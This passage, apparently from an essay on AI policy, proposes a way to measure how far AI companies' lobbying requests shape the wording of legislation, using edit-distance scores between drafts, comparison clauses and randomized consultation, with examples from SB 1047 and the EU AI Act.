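Research on other federal rules shows why access is a poor measure of influence. Alexander Love's study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, as described by Tran and colleagues, found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule from a legal challenge. Other researchers, however, have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best a weak link between what commenters asked for and what the rules contained.

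A study of AI laws could start with the exact wording that companies requested and compare it with successive drafts. Let d be the number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn a clause into the version a company wanted. The clause's movement towards the request is

m = (d₀ − d₁) / d₀

where d₀ is the distance in the draft before the request and d₁ is the distance in the next draft. If the distance falls from 40 words to 10, m is 0.75. A score of 1 means that legislators adopted the company's wording in full, and a negative score means that the clause moved further away. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) presents software called DocuToads that measures changes between drafts in this way, and applies it to 20 pieces of EU legislation.

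Replacing "shall" with "may" changes only one word but turns a duty into an option. So besides counting words, people would have to judge whether each change weakened the clause, preferably without knowing who had asked for it.

The study would then need a comparison. Suppose companies ask legislators to weaken 50 clauses and 20 of them become weaker. If 10 out of 50 similar clauses that nobody complained about also become weaker, the companies' requests explain at most about half of the 20 changes. Researchers usually know only how many of the companies' requests were granted. For example, legislators granted at least part of six out of nine requests that Anthropic made on SB 1047, but nobody has counted how often they changed similar provisions that no company had mentioned. Yew and Judge give a smaller example from the EU. In 2021 Google asked for the AI Act to exclude open-source software,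 and the final text exempts much of it. Google also argued that privacy techniques would make it hard to comply with the Act's data requirements, but the final text contains no explicit exemption for them.

Even this comparison could mislead, because companies may object most to badly written clauses that legislators would have corrected anyway. The European Commission's experts could have avoided this problem when drafting the code of practice by holding workshops with model providers on a randomly chosen half of its sections before the next draft, and on the other half afterwards. Any consistent difference between the two halves would have been due to the workshops. To find out whether the companies' influence amounted to capture, a separate panel would have to judge whether the changes left the public worse off.

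The method would still miss requests that companies make in conversation, so it would tend to underestimate their influence. Legislatures could reduce this gap by publishing every amendment proposed to them from outside, with its date and the sender's name.
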